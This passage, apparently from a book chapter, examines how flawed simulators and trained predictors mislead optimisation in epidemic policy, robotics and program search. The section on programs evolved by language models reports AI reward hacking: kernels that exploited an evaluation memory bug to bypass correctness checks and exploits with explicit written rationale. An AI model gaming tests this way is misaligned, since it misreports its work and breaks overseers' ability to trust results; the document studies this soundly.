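Elbanna and colleagues accurately forecast how many students would arrive infected. They estimated 198 in July and later 270, and the university found 288 cases between 12 and 23 August. Their forecast for the following weeks was wrong. The simulated outbreak faded within about 20 days, but on campus the share of positive tests rose to 2.86 per cent on 30 August. On 2 September the university told undergraduates to leave their homes only for classes, food and other essentials for two weeks. By 12 September the share of positive tests had dropped to 0.25 per cent.

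Goldenfeld said at a press briefing on 2 September that the model did not include students who knew they were infected but still attended or even hosted parties. He told CU-CitizenAccess in an email that the team had allowed for some people ignoring the rules, but not for this behaviour. In the University of Illinois Archives' *Nigel Goldenfeld Interview, Part 1* (2023), he said the only thing the team had not modelled was the share of people who would break the rules on testing, isolation and quarantine. He added that these tended to be the most socially active students, which would give each of them more influence on the spread of infection than an average student.

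Some students also ignored calls from contact tracers, and tracing took longer than the team had assumed. Test results took 11.2 hours on average over the semester, more than twice the five hours assumed. Elbanna told The Daily Illini that the delays had contributed to the surge, but probably less than the large parties and the failures to isolate.

A colleague, Brent Roberts, who directed the university's Center for Social and Behavioral Science, had written on 16 August that the university should plan for more non-complying students than it cared to admit. Elbanna and colleagues also warned that non-compliance could be "very destructive", but their warning did not change the model's output.

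### The rival forecast

Two other researchers at the university, Eric Jakobsson and Santiago Núñez-Corrales, came closer with their own model. Over the summer they forecast at least 2,000 cases in the autumn unless the authorities brought back the ban on indoor service in bars and restaurants. In August they put the peak at between 1,300 and 2,800 cases, depending on the measures, and by Jakobsson's account they predicted its date to within a day or two.

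Jakobsson wrote in September that it had never occurred to them that many people would refuse to isolate, and that "if the positives won't isolate, it all falls apart". They had also underestimated the benefit of the university's testing. Some of their errors may therefore have cancelled out, so it doesn't follow that they had a better model of student behaviour.

Their forecast also covered the whole community, not just the university. Champaign County's total rose from 1,766 cases on 15 August to 7,114 on 3 November, an increase of more than 5,300. The forecast of "at least 2,000" is consistent with that increase but not close to it. It looks accurate mainly when compared with the university's own count, which is a different quantity.

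### A wrong forecast, or a wrong choice?

In the terms used earlier, the campus had a large shortfall. Whether it also had any regret depends on what else the university could have done.

One decision is fairly easy to check. Administrators had originally planned to test everyone once a week, and the Deccan Herald reported that the model persuaded them to test twice. Suppose that only a share c of people take their tests and isolate when positive, and that the rest behave as if there were no testing. If testing multiplies the reproduction number by M when everyone complies, it now multiplies it by

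M_c = 1 − c(1 − M)

| Share who comply | Weekly tests | Twice-weekly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

With 60 per cent compliance, testing twice a week achieves only slightly more than weekly testing would if everyone complied. The forecast is therefore seriously wrong, but testing twice a week is still better than testing once whenever compliance is the same for both schedules. The two schedules would be equally good if everyone complied with weekly tests but the extra tests annoyed people so much that compliance fell to 54 per cent.

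A modest change in transmission can multiply the number of cases. If 200 infected students arrive and each case infects R others, with R below 1, the total is 200 + 200R + 200R² + …, or 200/(1 − R). A total of 686 corresponds to an R of 0.71, and a total of 2,645 to an R of 0.92. This calculation is rough, because R changed during the semester and infections kept arriving from outside, but it shows why a forecast of case numbers can be wrong by a factor of four while the comparison between two testing schedules holds.

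The comparison between testing and measures that don't depend on infected people's cooperation is less secure. Testing twice a week cuts transmission by 55 per cent if everyone complies and by 33 per cent if 60 per cent do. A hypothetical second measure, perhaps closing the bars, cuts it by 40 per cent either way. A simulator set to full compliance would rank testing first, but the second measure would be better on a campus with 60 per cent compliance. Testing is better only when compliance is above about 72 per cent. The university's records cannot show whether such a reversal happened, because the university kept testing throughout the semester.

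The Illinois team compared a few hand-built packages rather than searching with a genetic algorithm, and the university adopted nearly all the measures at once. An automated search for the cheapest plan could have relied much more heavily on the isolation assumption, for example by reopening more classrooms and bars until the simulated epidemic was only just under control. The case is therefore evidence about a faulty assumption in an agent-based model, and only indirect evidence about what happens when a search optimises against one.

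### What the programme achieved

Ranoa and colleagues present the same semester as a success. The university carried out more than a million tests between August and December, and nobody in a campus community of about 50,000 went to hospital with COVID-19 or died of it. Contact tracers found no evidence of spread in classrooms. In the surrounding county, deaths were less than a quarter of the number expected from a comparison of 251 US counties with large universities, and cases were about a third lower than expected.

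The absence of deaths is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the infected people were students, and COVID-19 seldom kills people of that age. The comparison between counties is more informative. It adjusts for age, social vulnerability and differences between states, but not for every other difference between counties. Ranoa and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and cannot tell which of the measures were effective.

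Goldenfeld makes a different comparison in the University of Illinois Archives interview, with Eastern Illinois University, which did not have the programme. About 25 to 28 per cent of tests there were positive at around the same time, roughly ten times the peak at Urbana-Champaign. But most campuses that reopened tested only people with symptoms or a known exposure, which produces a higher share of positive tests even if the virus is equally common. The true difference in infection rates may therefore have been much smaller than tenfold.

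Ranoa and colleagues also report that the full programme would still have kept the reproduction number at a manageable 0.5 if only 60 per cent of people had complied. The paper does not date this calculation, but it was almost certainly made after the semester began, so the team had probably not used it to check the plan against poor compliance beforehand. Goldenfeld said that the team arrived at 60 per cent by adjusting the model until it reproduced the outbreak, and the paper dates a related analysis of compliance to mid-October. Test records support the figure, since about 60 per cent of students kept closely to the testing schedule, although taking a test is not the same as isolating after a positive one.

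The value of 0.5 was also optimistic. Ranoa and colleagues estimated the reproduction number from actual cases and found that it sometimes fell as low as 0.5 but was often between 0.75 and 0.85, and that it rose above 1 in four separate periods. The programme brought each of these increases under control, but with less margin than in the model.

The choice most likely to have been wrong was how the university brought students back. Goldenfeld said that the modellers had recommended a staged return with screening on entry, and that as far as he remembered the university did not want to do this. In January 2021 it did stage the return, and there was no comparable spike. The two semesters differed in other ways, so this does not prove that staging would have prevented the August outbreak. If staging would have prevented it, the regret came from rejecting the modellers' advice rather than from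 following the model.

### When the policy changes the behaviour

Putting the right compliance rate into the simulator may not be enough, because compliance may depend on the policy itself. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic models in 1976, in what is now known as the Lucas critique. Relationships in past data partly reflect how people responded to the policies of the time. If the government changes the policy, people may change their behaviour, and a model calibrated to the old behaviour will then give wrong predictions.

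When Ranoa and colleagues compared their model with the recorded cases in Illinois, compliance appeared to vary between about 50 and 70 per cent, and was highest during the two weeks of restrictions in September. Suppose a planner had calibrated the model to those two weeks and used it to decide whether to lift the restrictions. At 70 per cent compliance, twice-weekly testing multiplies transmission by 0.61. If compliance falls to 50 per cent once the restrictions end, the multiplier becomes 0.72, and transmission is 18 per cent higher than the model predicts. A forecast reproduction number of 0.9 would become 1.06, so the outbreak would grow instead of shrinking. The 18 per cent is in addition to any increase the planner had expected from extra social contacts.

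The example depends on compliance that the researchers inferred from case numbers rather than observed. They note that their estimate changes with the number of infections from outside the campus. Even if compliance rose in September, the restrictions may not have been the reason. The chancellor had just warned that the outbreak could end in-person teaching, and the spike itself may have frightened students. According to Goldenfeld, cases had begun to fall before the order.

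A modeller can replace the fixed rate c with a function c(x), so that compliance depends on the plan x. This matters more for a search than for a single forecast, because with a fixed rate a genetic algorithm can keep making the rules stricter without reducing compliance in the simulation. But estimating c(x) requires data on how the same people behave under different policies, and hardly any exist at the start of an epidemic. Rebecca Smith, the epidemiologist on the Illinois team, told The Daily Illini that modellers don't like to make up numbers where no data exist. However, leaving out non-compliance means assuming 100 per cent compliance.

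A planner who re-optimises as data arrive can follow changes in compliance after they happen, but cannot foresee how people will respond to an untried rule. For the spring semester, the Illinois team began working with social scientists, who used surveys and focus groups to find out why students made the choices they did.

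## Evolved solutions that rely on faults in the simulator

A wrong contact rate or a missing group of party-goers distorts a forecast whether or not anyone optimises against the model. An automated search adds to the damage, because it favours the allocations whose losses the model understates most. Let e(x) = J_R(x) − J_M(x) be the amount by which the simulator understates the loss of allocation x. Then

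J_M(x) = J_R(x) − e(x)

A candidate can therefore have a low J_M(x) because its real loss is low or because a large error favours it. The error may come from an artefact, a feature of the simulator that affects scores but has no counterpart in the target system. If only a few odd allocations trigger the artefact, a planner who tries a dozen sensible plans will probably never encounter it, but a genetic algorithm that tries thousands may well do so.

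### How selection finds an artefact

The invented town again has 200 children, 600 adults, 200 older people and 300 doses. Suppose the programmer forgot that a mutation could make an entry negative, and the simulator vaccinates nobody in a group with a negative entry. A mutation changes candidate E from (160, 20, 120) to (160, −40, 120). This list totals 240, so the repair step multiplies each entry by 1.25, which gives (200, −50, 150). The total is 300, as the budget requires, but the simulator vaccinates 350 people.

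Fewer simulated people fall ill, so the program selects this candidate as a parent. Its offspring inherit the negative entry, and a mutation that makes the entry more negative frees more doses for the other groups. The search can continue this way until it reaches (200, −100, 200), which covers every child and every older person with 400 doses. The algorithm only compares scores, so a mutation that triggers the fault spreads in the same way as one that improves the plan.

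New random seeds do not remove the extra doses, which are present in every replication. A longer search is more likely to trigger the fault, because it has more chances to produce the first negative entry.

### Coding faults, approximations and missing constraints

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people who ran them. They chose these from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the collection is good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does.

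In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft that land on a carrier and catch a cable. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. Some solutions produced a force too large for the computer to store, and a coding fault let the stored number roll over to zero. Because solutions scored better when they put less stress on the aircraft and pilot, these solutions received perfect scores.

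A simulator can also contain a numerical approximation that works well for ordinary candidates and badly for unusual ones. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with very few cells. The bottom of such a robot could sink into the ground between two of the long steps. The simulator then corrected the error by pushing it upwards, which added energy that the robot used to vibrate across the floor. The approximation was easy to exploit because the robot's design controlled the size of the error. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the calculation of the time step.

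The third kind of fault is a missing constraint, where the program works as written but nobody has stated a requirement that every expert takes for granted. An evolutionary search for a lens system beat the designs from an earlier, non-evolutionary method by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. Correcting one fault gives little idea of how many remain. When the physicists corrected their model and ran the search again, the result broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

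The program that calculates the score can be at fault too. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for software repairs that scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct answers in a set of files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score. The researchers discovered the reason only when they inspected the programs by hand.

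A suspiciously good result is sometimes correct. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a standard logic problem and got a solution with fewer rules than seemed possible. He tested it on every possible input and it was always correct, because it used the order in which the program evaluated the rules. An epidemic planner cannot test an allocation on every possible epidemic, so it matters more to explain why an unexpectedly good one works.

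### How much noise a simulator should contain

Robotics researchers can check whether an evolved solution depends on a fault in the simulator by running it on the real robot. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, did this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot's motors and sensors, and evolved small neural networks to control the robot. One task was to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting four cardboard cylinders. The other was to drive towards a desk lamp.

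A real sensor gives slightly different readings in identical situations. The researchers therefore added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors at one of three levels: none, the amount they had measured on the robot, or twice that amount. They ran the evolutionary search five times for each level and task, 30 runs in all, with 64 controllers in the starting population and 1,000 evaluations per run. They then ran evolved controllers on the robot and gave each controller two marks out of ten, one for its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely its behaviour on the robot matched the simulation.

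| Task | Noise in the simulator | Average mark in simulation | Average mark for the match | Range of marks for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4–8 |
| | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7–9 |
| | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5–8 |
| Finding the lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4–8 |
| | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6–10 |
| | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2–7 |

The match was best at the measured level of noise in both tasks. However, the researchers assigned the marks subjectively, and with five runs per row the ranges overlap. The individual failures are more convincing because Jakobi and colleagues could explain how they happened.

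In a simulator without noise, one controller evolved to circle the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees every time. The real robot never turns exactly the same way twice, so it drifted off this path. The controller ignored the sensors on one side, and the robot hit obstacles there.

With double noise, a different controller came to depend on the noise. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, neither sensor received enough light to drive the robot forwards. In the simulator, noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot advanced. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp. The controller scored 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 out of 10 for how well that behaviour matched reality.

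The second failure is a reason not to add noise simply as a precaution. Some roboticists had proposed that extra noise would blur a simulator's other errors, so that no solution could depend on them. Jakobi and colleagues found only inconclusive support for this. Their simulator left out the differences between individual sensors, though, and the right amount of noise seemed to make up for that.

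If an epidemic simulator has too little randomness, evolutionary search could favour a lockdown timed to the exact day of the predicted peak. If it has too much, the search could favour leaving a town without vaccine because its simulated outbreaks often die out by chance.

### Real trials as a second objective

A simulator may be accurate for some solutions and badly wrong for others. The transferability approach, which Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, introduce, uses a few real trials to learn which are which. The engineers run a few solutions on the robot and measure how far the results differ from the simulation. They then fit a function that predicts this difference from a description of a solution, such as how long each foot touches the ground. If D̂(x) is the predicted difference, the search now has two objectives:

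minimise J_M(x) and D̂(x)

A candidate survives unless another does at least as well on both objectives and better on one.

Suppose a walking robot has a gait that slides it along on its belly. The gait covers 100 centimetres in simulation but only 20 in reality, because the simulator gets the friction wrong. An upright gait covers 70 centimetres in simulation and 65 in reality. The fitted function will then predict a gap of about 80 centimetres for belly-sliding gaits and 5 for upright ones. A new belly-sliding gait that covers 110 centimetres in simulation can no longer displace an upright gait that covers 75, although it would have won on distance alone.

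The method depends on the description, because the function cannot separate the two kinds of gait unless the description records whether the belly touches the ground. The function is also a learned model, so a search can exploit its errors too. A small gap between simulation and reality ensures a small shortfall, but avoiding gaits that the simulator gets wrong can still cause regret, because one of them may be the best real gait.

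Real trials can also be used to refine solutions evolved in simulation or to choose among them. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a Khepera robot in which controllers transferred badly from simulation but became robust after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose researchers evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation. When the robot was damaged, it physically tried some of these gaits and in under two minutes found one that still worked.

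Even tests on real hardware can mislead if they use only one machine. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip, and after 5,000 generations it could distinguish perfectly between two signals. But it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. A vaccination plan that did well in one city's trial could similarly depend on local conditions.

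A health department could replace the real trials with a detailed simulator. For example, it could run a few allocations in an agent-based model to learn where a faster compartmental model is unreliable. The second objective would then protect against faults in the faster model, but not against faults that both models share.

### Programs evolved by language models

In the searches above, candidates change at random. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the new candidates, which are computer programs. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in research on computer systems. The language model receives the problem and some earlier programs with their scores, then writes a new program. An evaluator runs the new program on a fixed set of test workloads and scores it. The search stores the result, selects programs for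 the next prompt and repeats.

In one case, the search found a way of balancing work across graphics processors that ran five times as fast as the best known method. In most of the case studies, it matched or beat the best human solutions within hours, for at most tens of dollars per study. The evaluator is usually a simulator, because real systems often have too much code for a language model to read at once and a simulation can be orders of magnitude faster.

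Cheng and colleagues argue that this field suits automated search because its results are easy to verify. Researchers can measure a program's speed and check that a load balancer has scheduled every task. The equivalent check in the invented town, counting the people vaccinated, would have caught the negative doses. But measurements made in a simulator are only as accurate as the simulator. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to build simulators of complex systems that are faithful and take little compute to run, as does a follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025).

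Sakana AI ran into trouble even though its system tested programs on real hardware. In February 2025, Lange, Prasad and colleagues announced an evolutionary search for faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors, in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. They reported speedups of up to 381 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and released about 30,000 kernels. The median speedup was only 1.34 times, so the extreme results most needed explaining.

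Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. A fault in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels bypass the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana AI admitted the problem, apologised and said it had made the evaluation more robust.

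The company's researchers then looked for weaknesses in the tasks themselves. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used test of machine-written kernels. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded the nearly 90 tasks they considered faulty.

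One faulty task ended with softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The preceding steps had reduced each list to a single number, whose share is always 1. An evolved kernel therefore returned a constant, and was about 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The answer was correct, but the task no longer measured how fast a kernel could do the long calculation before softmax.

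The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 overstates the effect of such tricks. The researchers excluded most of the tasks because a language model judged that the PyTorch program used for comparison did unnecessary work. In one of these tasks, a kernel was 51 times as fast as the comparison program because it multiplied by a diagonal matrix efficiently and the program did not. The kernel works correctly, but the weak baseline exaggerates its speedup, much as comparing an optimised vaccine plan with random vaccination exaggerates the plan's gains.

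Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several input sizes, starting conditions and random seeds, and times it in more than one way. Their search reached speedups of up to about 2.5 times on most tasks in this benchmark. Some kernels still lost their advantage when the input size changed, and the advantage of others depended on the hardware. One kernel ran 1.14 times as fast as PyTorch on the H100 processor used in the search but only 0.77 times as fast on an A6000, so the ranking of the two reversed between real machines without any cheating.

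*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies the problem on a larger scale, with thousands of runs by three language models in five set-ups. The researchers withhold a set of realistic tasks from the models during the search. A program that improves its score on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones has probably exploited the scoring.

Language models also differ from random mutation in that they can understand a fault before they use it. A comment in the softmax kernel explains that the result for a single value is "always 1.0". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes many recent exploits that look deliberate and cites a finding that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of episodes. Blind selection finds a fault only when a mutation happens to exploit it and score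 better, whereas a language model that can read the simulator's code may find it directly.

### What an epidemic artefact might look like

The following examples are hypothetical. Suppose a vaccine takes two weeks to protect people, but the simulator makes every dose work immediately. There are 1,000 doses for two towns of 1,000 people each. Without the vaccine, 600 people in the first town would catch the virus, 300 of them in the next two weeks. In the second town, 500 people would catch it, all after those two weeks.

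| Town that gets the vaccine | Total infections in the simulator | Total infections in reality |
|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 800 |
| Second | 600 | 600 |

The simulator favours the first town, which leads to a shortfall of 300 infections and a regret of 200. A search that could also choose the timing might hold back all the doses until an outbreak appeared, then vaccinate people the day before they met a case. This plan would work perfectly in the simulator but fail in reality.

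An omission in the contact data could have a similar effect. If a modeller includes care workers' contacts at home but forgets those at work, simulated care workers will infect few people, so a search for the best vaccine allocation will tend to give their doses to someone else. A search for the least costly restrictions would lift the rules at their workplaces first, since this causes no simulated infections.

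Matrajt and colleagues' published model of 16 Asian cities contains a rule that a search could exploit. The model allows no outbreak, even a small one, in a city where each case infects fewer than one other person on average. A few extra doses can therefore prevent a whole simulated epidemic if they bring a city below that threshold. The researchers did not score the winning allocations in a model without this rule, so it is unknown how much those allocations depend on it.

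## Evolving policies against predictors trained on data

A simulator can be wrong because a programmer wrote a bad rule. A model trained on past data has fewer hand-written rules, but it is unreliable for rarely tried policies, and a search for better policies produces many of those. Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) used such a model to design COVID-19 restrictions in *From Prediction to Prescription*. Their method, evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription (ESP), uses two neural networks. The predictor learns from past cases and restrictions how the epidemic responds. The prescriptor proposes restrictions, and evolution improves it by scoring its proposals with the predictor, which is a surrogate for the real world.

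### The two networks

The training data came from an Oxford University database that records daily cases and restrictions in most countries. The researchers used eight kinds of restriction, each with a level from 0 (no measures) up to 2, 3 or 4. For workplaces, level 1 means closing or working from home is recommended, level 2 means some sectors must close, and level 3 means all but essential workplaces must close.

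The predictor's inputs are the levels of all eight restrictions over the past 21 days, A, and the growth ratios over the same 21 days, r. A growth ratio is the weekly average of new cases divided by the same average one day earlier, with an adjustment for people who have already had the virus. The output is the next day's ratio:

R̂ = (1 − g(A)) h(r)

Here h(r) is the growth expected from the recent course of the epidemic, and g(A), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that growth that the restrictions remove. To forecast further ahead, the program uses each day's prediction as an input for the next day's.

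The researchers built several constraints into the predictor because they had little data. Restrictions and past growth act through separate factors, as the formula shows. Making a restriction stricter can never reduce g, which the program ensures by keeping almost all the weights in that part of the network non-negative. New cases also fall to zero as the number of recorded cases approaches the whole population. These constraints rule out some absurd forecasts, but also some real effects. In two of the campus models described earlier, moving classes online increased infections once the university tested everyone, an effect this predictor could not represent.

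Miikkulainen and colleagues trained the predictor on data up to 6 May 2020 and tested it on the next 14 days in 20 countries. Its forecast of total cases was wrong by 42 per cent on average, compared with 64 per cent for the best of the simpler methods.

The prescriptor's inputs are the last 21 growth ratios, and its outputs are the levels of the eight restrictions for that day. It has just under 1,000 adjustable numbers, which evolution changes by crossing and mutation. The search ran for 110 generations with 250 candidates in each. Every candidate set the restrictions in 20 countries for 180 simulated days, and the search had two objectives:

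minimise the average number of predicted new cases

minimise the average total stringency, the sum of the eight levels

Stringency is a proxy for economic cost. The search returns a Pareto front, a set of prescriptors that no other candidate found beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. Officials can then choose a trade-off between cases and restrictions.

The full method is a loop of five steps:

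1. Train the predictor on past data.
2. Evolve prescriptors, using the predictor to score them.
3. Apply the best prescriptor in the real world.
4. Add the resulting data to the training set.
5. Repeat.

Miikkulainen and colleagues did not carry out the third step, because no authority was using the system to make decisions. They could still retrain the predictor as governments changed their restrictions, but the new data described the policies governments had chosen. If the predictor overrates an unusual policy, data from trying that policy would correct the error. Without such data, the next search can favour the policy again because of the same error.

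### Open one week, partly closed the next

For the United States in May 2020, one prescriptor from the middle of the Pareto front alternated between weeks with workplaces open and weeks with them partly closed. Others repeatedly opened and closed schools. Miikkulainen and colleagues regarded this as a creative solution. The available interventions did not include shorter school weeks or having staff take turns at home, so the prescriptors could only approximate such partial closures by switching.

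This is plausible. The levels are whole numbers, so a policy can average 1.5 only by switching between them. A workplace that opens every other week also has roughly half the usual contacts.

The rival explanation is that the predictor scored these policies wrongly because its training data contained little switching. By May 2020, many countries had imposed restrictions once and were only beginning to lift them. Miikkulainen and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data on lifting restrictions. They probably had even less on repeatedly lifting and reimposing them.

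The constraints limit this error, but it can still be large. Since stricter measures cannot reduce g, its value for an alternating policy must lie between the values for constantly open and constantly closed workplaces, but it can lie anywhere in that range. Suppose that h stays at 1.3, and that g is 0.20 with workplaces open and 0.30 with them closed. Cases then grow by 4 per cent a day with workplaces open and shrink by 9 per cent a day with them closed. If the predictor predicts a g of 0.28 for alternation, it predicts that cases will shrink by about 6 per cent a day, which is most of the benefit of closure for half the stringency. If the true value is 0.22, cases grow by 1.4 per cent a day and are 12 times as high after 180 days.

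The forecasts' uncertainty ranges are a weak safeguard. The researchers calculated them from the predictor's errors on past data, and tested the method on randomly chosen days in the 17 countries where the predictor was most accurate. The test shows the predictor's typical errors on policies those countries used, which may be a poor guide to its errors on alternation.

The prescriptor's inputs include neither the date nor its own earlier restrictions, so it can switch only in response to changes in the growth ratio. Its weekly switching therefore suggests that the predicted ratio reacts to restrictions within days, whereas in reality about two weeks pass between infection and the detection of a case.

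Researchers could decide between the two explanations using data from places that actually alternated restrictions. They would compare these places with similar ones that kept steady restrictions of the same average stringency, and check whether a predictor trained without data from the alternating places forecast their cases correctly. They would need to measure growth over several cycles, because reporting delays blur the open and closed weeks together. Ideally, authorities would assign the schedules at random, because otherwise the places that alternate may be those where the outbreak is already mild.

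*Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) notes that Portugal and France had restrictions with a weekly rhythm for a time. But its measure of rhythm detects patterns that repeat every seven days, such as a weekend rule, which is different from closing workplaces every other week.

*Optimizing non-pharmaceutical intervention strategies against COVID-19 using artificial intelligence* (Janko, Reščič and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial check with a second model, which combines a compartmental model with machine learning that estimates how restrictions change its parameters. A genetic algorithm searched this model for strategies in which each set of restrictions lasted at least 1, 3, 7, 14 or 30 days. In the main setup, the 14-day minimum gave the best results. With almost five times as much computing, a 7-day minimum did better, but only negligibly.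 Frequent switching therefore gained almost nothing in this model. However, the machine-learning part was linear, so alternating between two levels has about the same effect as holding their average, and the model would hardly reward switching even if it worked in reality.

*Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, 2020) presents the alternating restrictions alongside an experiment on growing basil. Researchers grew plants under a few hundred combinations of light settings, trained a surrogate to predict flavour from the results, and used it to score about a million more combinations. The search favoured 18 hours of light a day, the maximum allowed. When the researchers removed the limit, it arrived at 24 hours, which surprised the biologists on the team. In the basil project, the researchers then grew plants under the best settings, so they did not have to rely on the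 surrogate's predictions alone.

### A competition scored by a predictor

The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a $500,000 prize competition that began in late 2020, used the same approach. In the first phase, teams submitted programs that forecast cases, and the organisers compared the forecasts with real case numbers over about three weeks. In the second, teams submitted programs that proposed schedules of 12 measures, including masks and testing, for 235 countries and regions. Meyerson and colleagues count 169 submitted policy programs and 102 teams from 23 countries.

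No government could follow several teams' schedules at once, so the organisers scored the programs with a standard predictor based on the one from ESP. A team could therefore do well by learning how this predictor behaved. *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, by Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, describes how one of the two winning teams, from Valencia in Spain, did this. The team found that if a set of measures stayed in place for about 21 days, the predictor settled on the same growth ratio in every region.

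The predictor's design explains this. After 21 days, its inputs contain no real observations, only the measures and its own earlier predictions, and none of these identify the country. The team could therefore calculate the long-run effect of about 55,000 combinations of measures in advance and look up the best trade-offs for any region.

Real countries do not behave so uniformly. Miikkulainen and colleagues found that their predictor forecast far fewer cases under Italy's March 2020 lockdown than the country recorded, perhaps because people there followed the rules less closely. The winning program thus used an artefact. This was legitimate in the competition, and the policies may still have been good, but their scores do not measure how well they would have worked in a country that departed from the common pattern.

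The other winning team came from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia and included some of Janko's co-authors. Their later forecasting model had an average error 5.9 times lower than the standard predictor's after 70 days. Part of this advantage may come from the cross-validation, which kept each test territory out of the training data but included the same months from other territories, so the model could learn from the same waves elsewhere. Even so, a gap this large is a reason to doubt small differences in the competition scores.

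### Evolving the entries further

Meyerson and colleagues started another evolutionary search from the submitted programs. Their method, RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI), first trains a neural network to imitate each program, because evolution cannot easily cross programs that people wrote in different ways. The copies were imperfect. Their ranking by predicted cases or by cost had a correlation of about 0.7 with the ranking of the originals.

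The 169 copies and 31 random networks formed the first generation, and the search ran for 100 generations. Each policy set measures for 90 days from 12 February 2021 in the 20 regions with the most deaths. Meyerson and colleagues repeated the search ten times, and also ran ten searches that started with only random networks. They scored every policy with the competition's standard predictor, both during evolution and in the final comparison.

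For about three-quarters of the best trade-offs among the copies, RHEA found a policy that was at least as good on both objectives and better on one. It also clearly outperformed the searches that started from random networks, which differed only in their starting population. This is good evidence that the experts' programs helped the search find policies with better scores.

The evolved policies' higher scores are much weaker evidence that they would have worked better in the 20 regions. An evolved policy can outscore an expert's because it would lead to fewer real cases or because the predictor's errors favour it more, and comparing the policies on the same predictor cannot show which is true. The experts also designed their programs for this predictor, so its errors may favour their policies too, but the evolved policies went through up to 100 further generations of selection. Forecasting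 programs from the competition's first phase could have provided a second set of scores. The search gave consistent results across ten repetitions, but all ten used the same predictor.

Meyerson and colleagues also estimate that decision-makers would almost always choose a RHEA policy. For each government, they take the stringency of its actual measures and select the policy with the fewest predicted cases at about that level. The estimate therefore assumes that governments would trust the predictor.

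RHEA's schedules changed more often than the experts' and had a stronger weekly rhythm. Evolution may have found a real opportunity that the experts missed, or further search may have exploited the predictor's errors more thoroughly. A simpler explanation is that neither objective penalised changes to the rules. Lozano and colleagues kept each set of measures for at least 14 days and preferred plans with few changes, because every change burdens society. Other teams may have avoided switching for similar reasons, which the scores did not reflect.

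### Forecasts over months

ESP scored policies over 180 days with a predictor that its developers had tested over 14 days. Small errors compound. If the predictor overestimates the daily growth ratio by 1 per cent, without any correction its forecast of daily cases is 15 per cent too high after 14 days and six times the correct figure after 180.

Zehtabian, Khodadadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting infections in the Covid-19 pandemic*, tested how accurately such predictors forecast later months. They had entered the competition, where their forecasts at one point ranked fifth, and afterwards compared three of their own models with the organisers' standard predictor. In one test they trained all four on data from January to July 2020 and forecast August to December. In the other they used all of 2020 for training and forecast January to April 2021.

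Models tuned to be accurate over days and weeks could diverge considerably over months. The best of the four combined a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, with SIR equations and measures of national culture. Zehtabian and colleagues still judged accuracy over several months to be very low, and found the SIR equations useful mainly for preventing runaway errors.

These tests compare forecasts with what happened under the measures that governments actually used. They show that a predictor can produce a large shortfall, but they do not show that it ranks policies wrongly. Zehtabian and colleagues point out that the competition's policy phase could not be evaluated with real-world data.

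### Use by governments

The Valencian team came closest to a real application. During the wave that began after Christmas 2020, they gave the regional government forecasts that accounted for the measures in force. Lozano and colleagues describe the forecasts as very accurate and valuable to the government, and XPRIZE credits the team with helping officials respond to a major surge. However, Lozano and colleagues could not test the policy program against real outcomes, and they listed its development within the government as future work.

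*Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023), which applies ESP to land use, reports that results from the competition informed decision-makers in some cases. This is evidence that the results had influence, but it doesn't show what the advice achieved.

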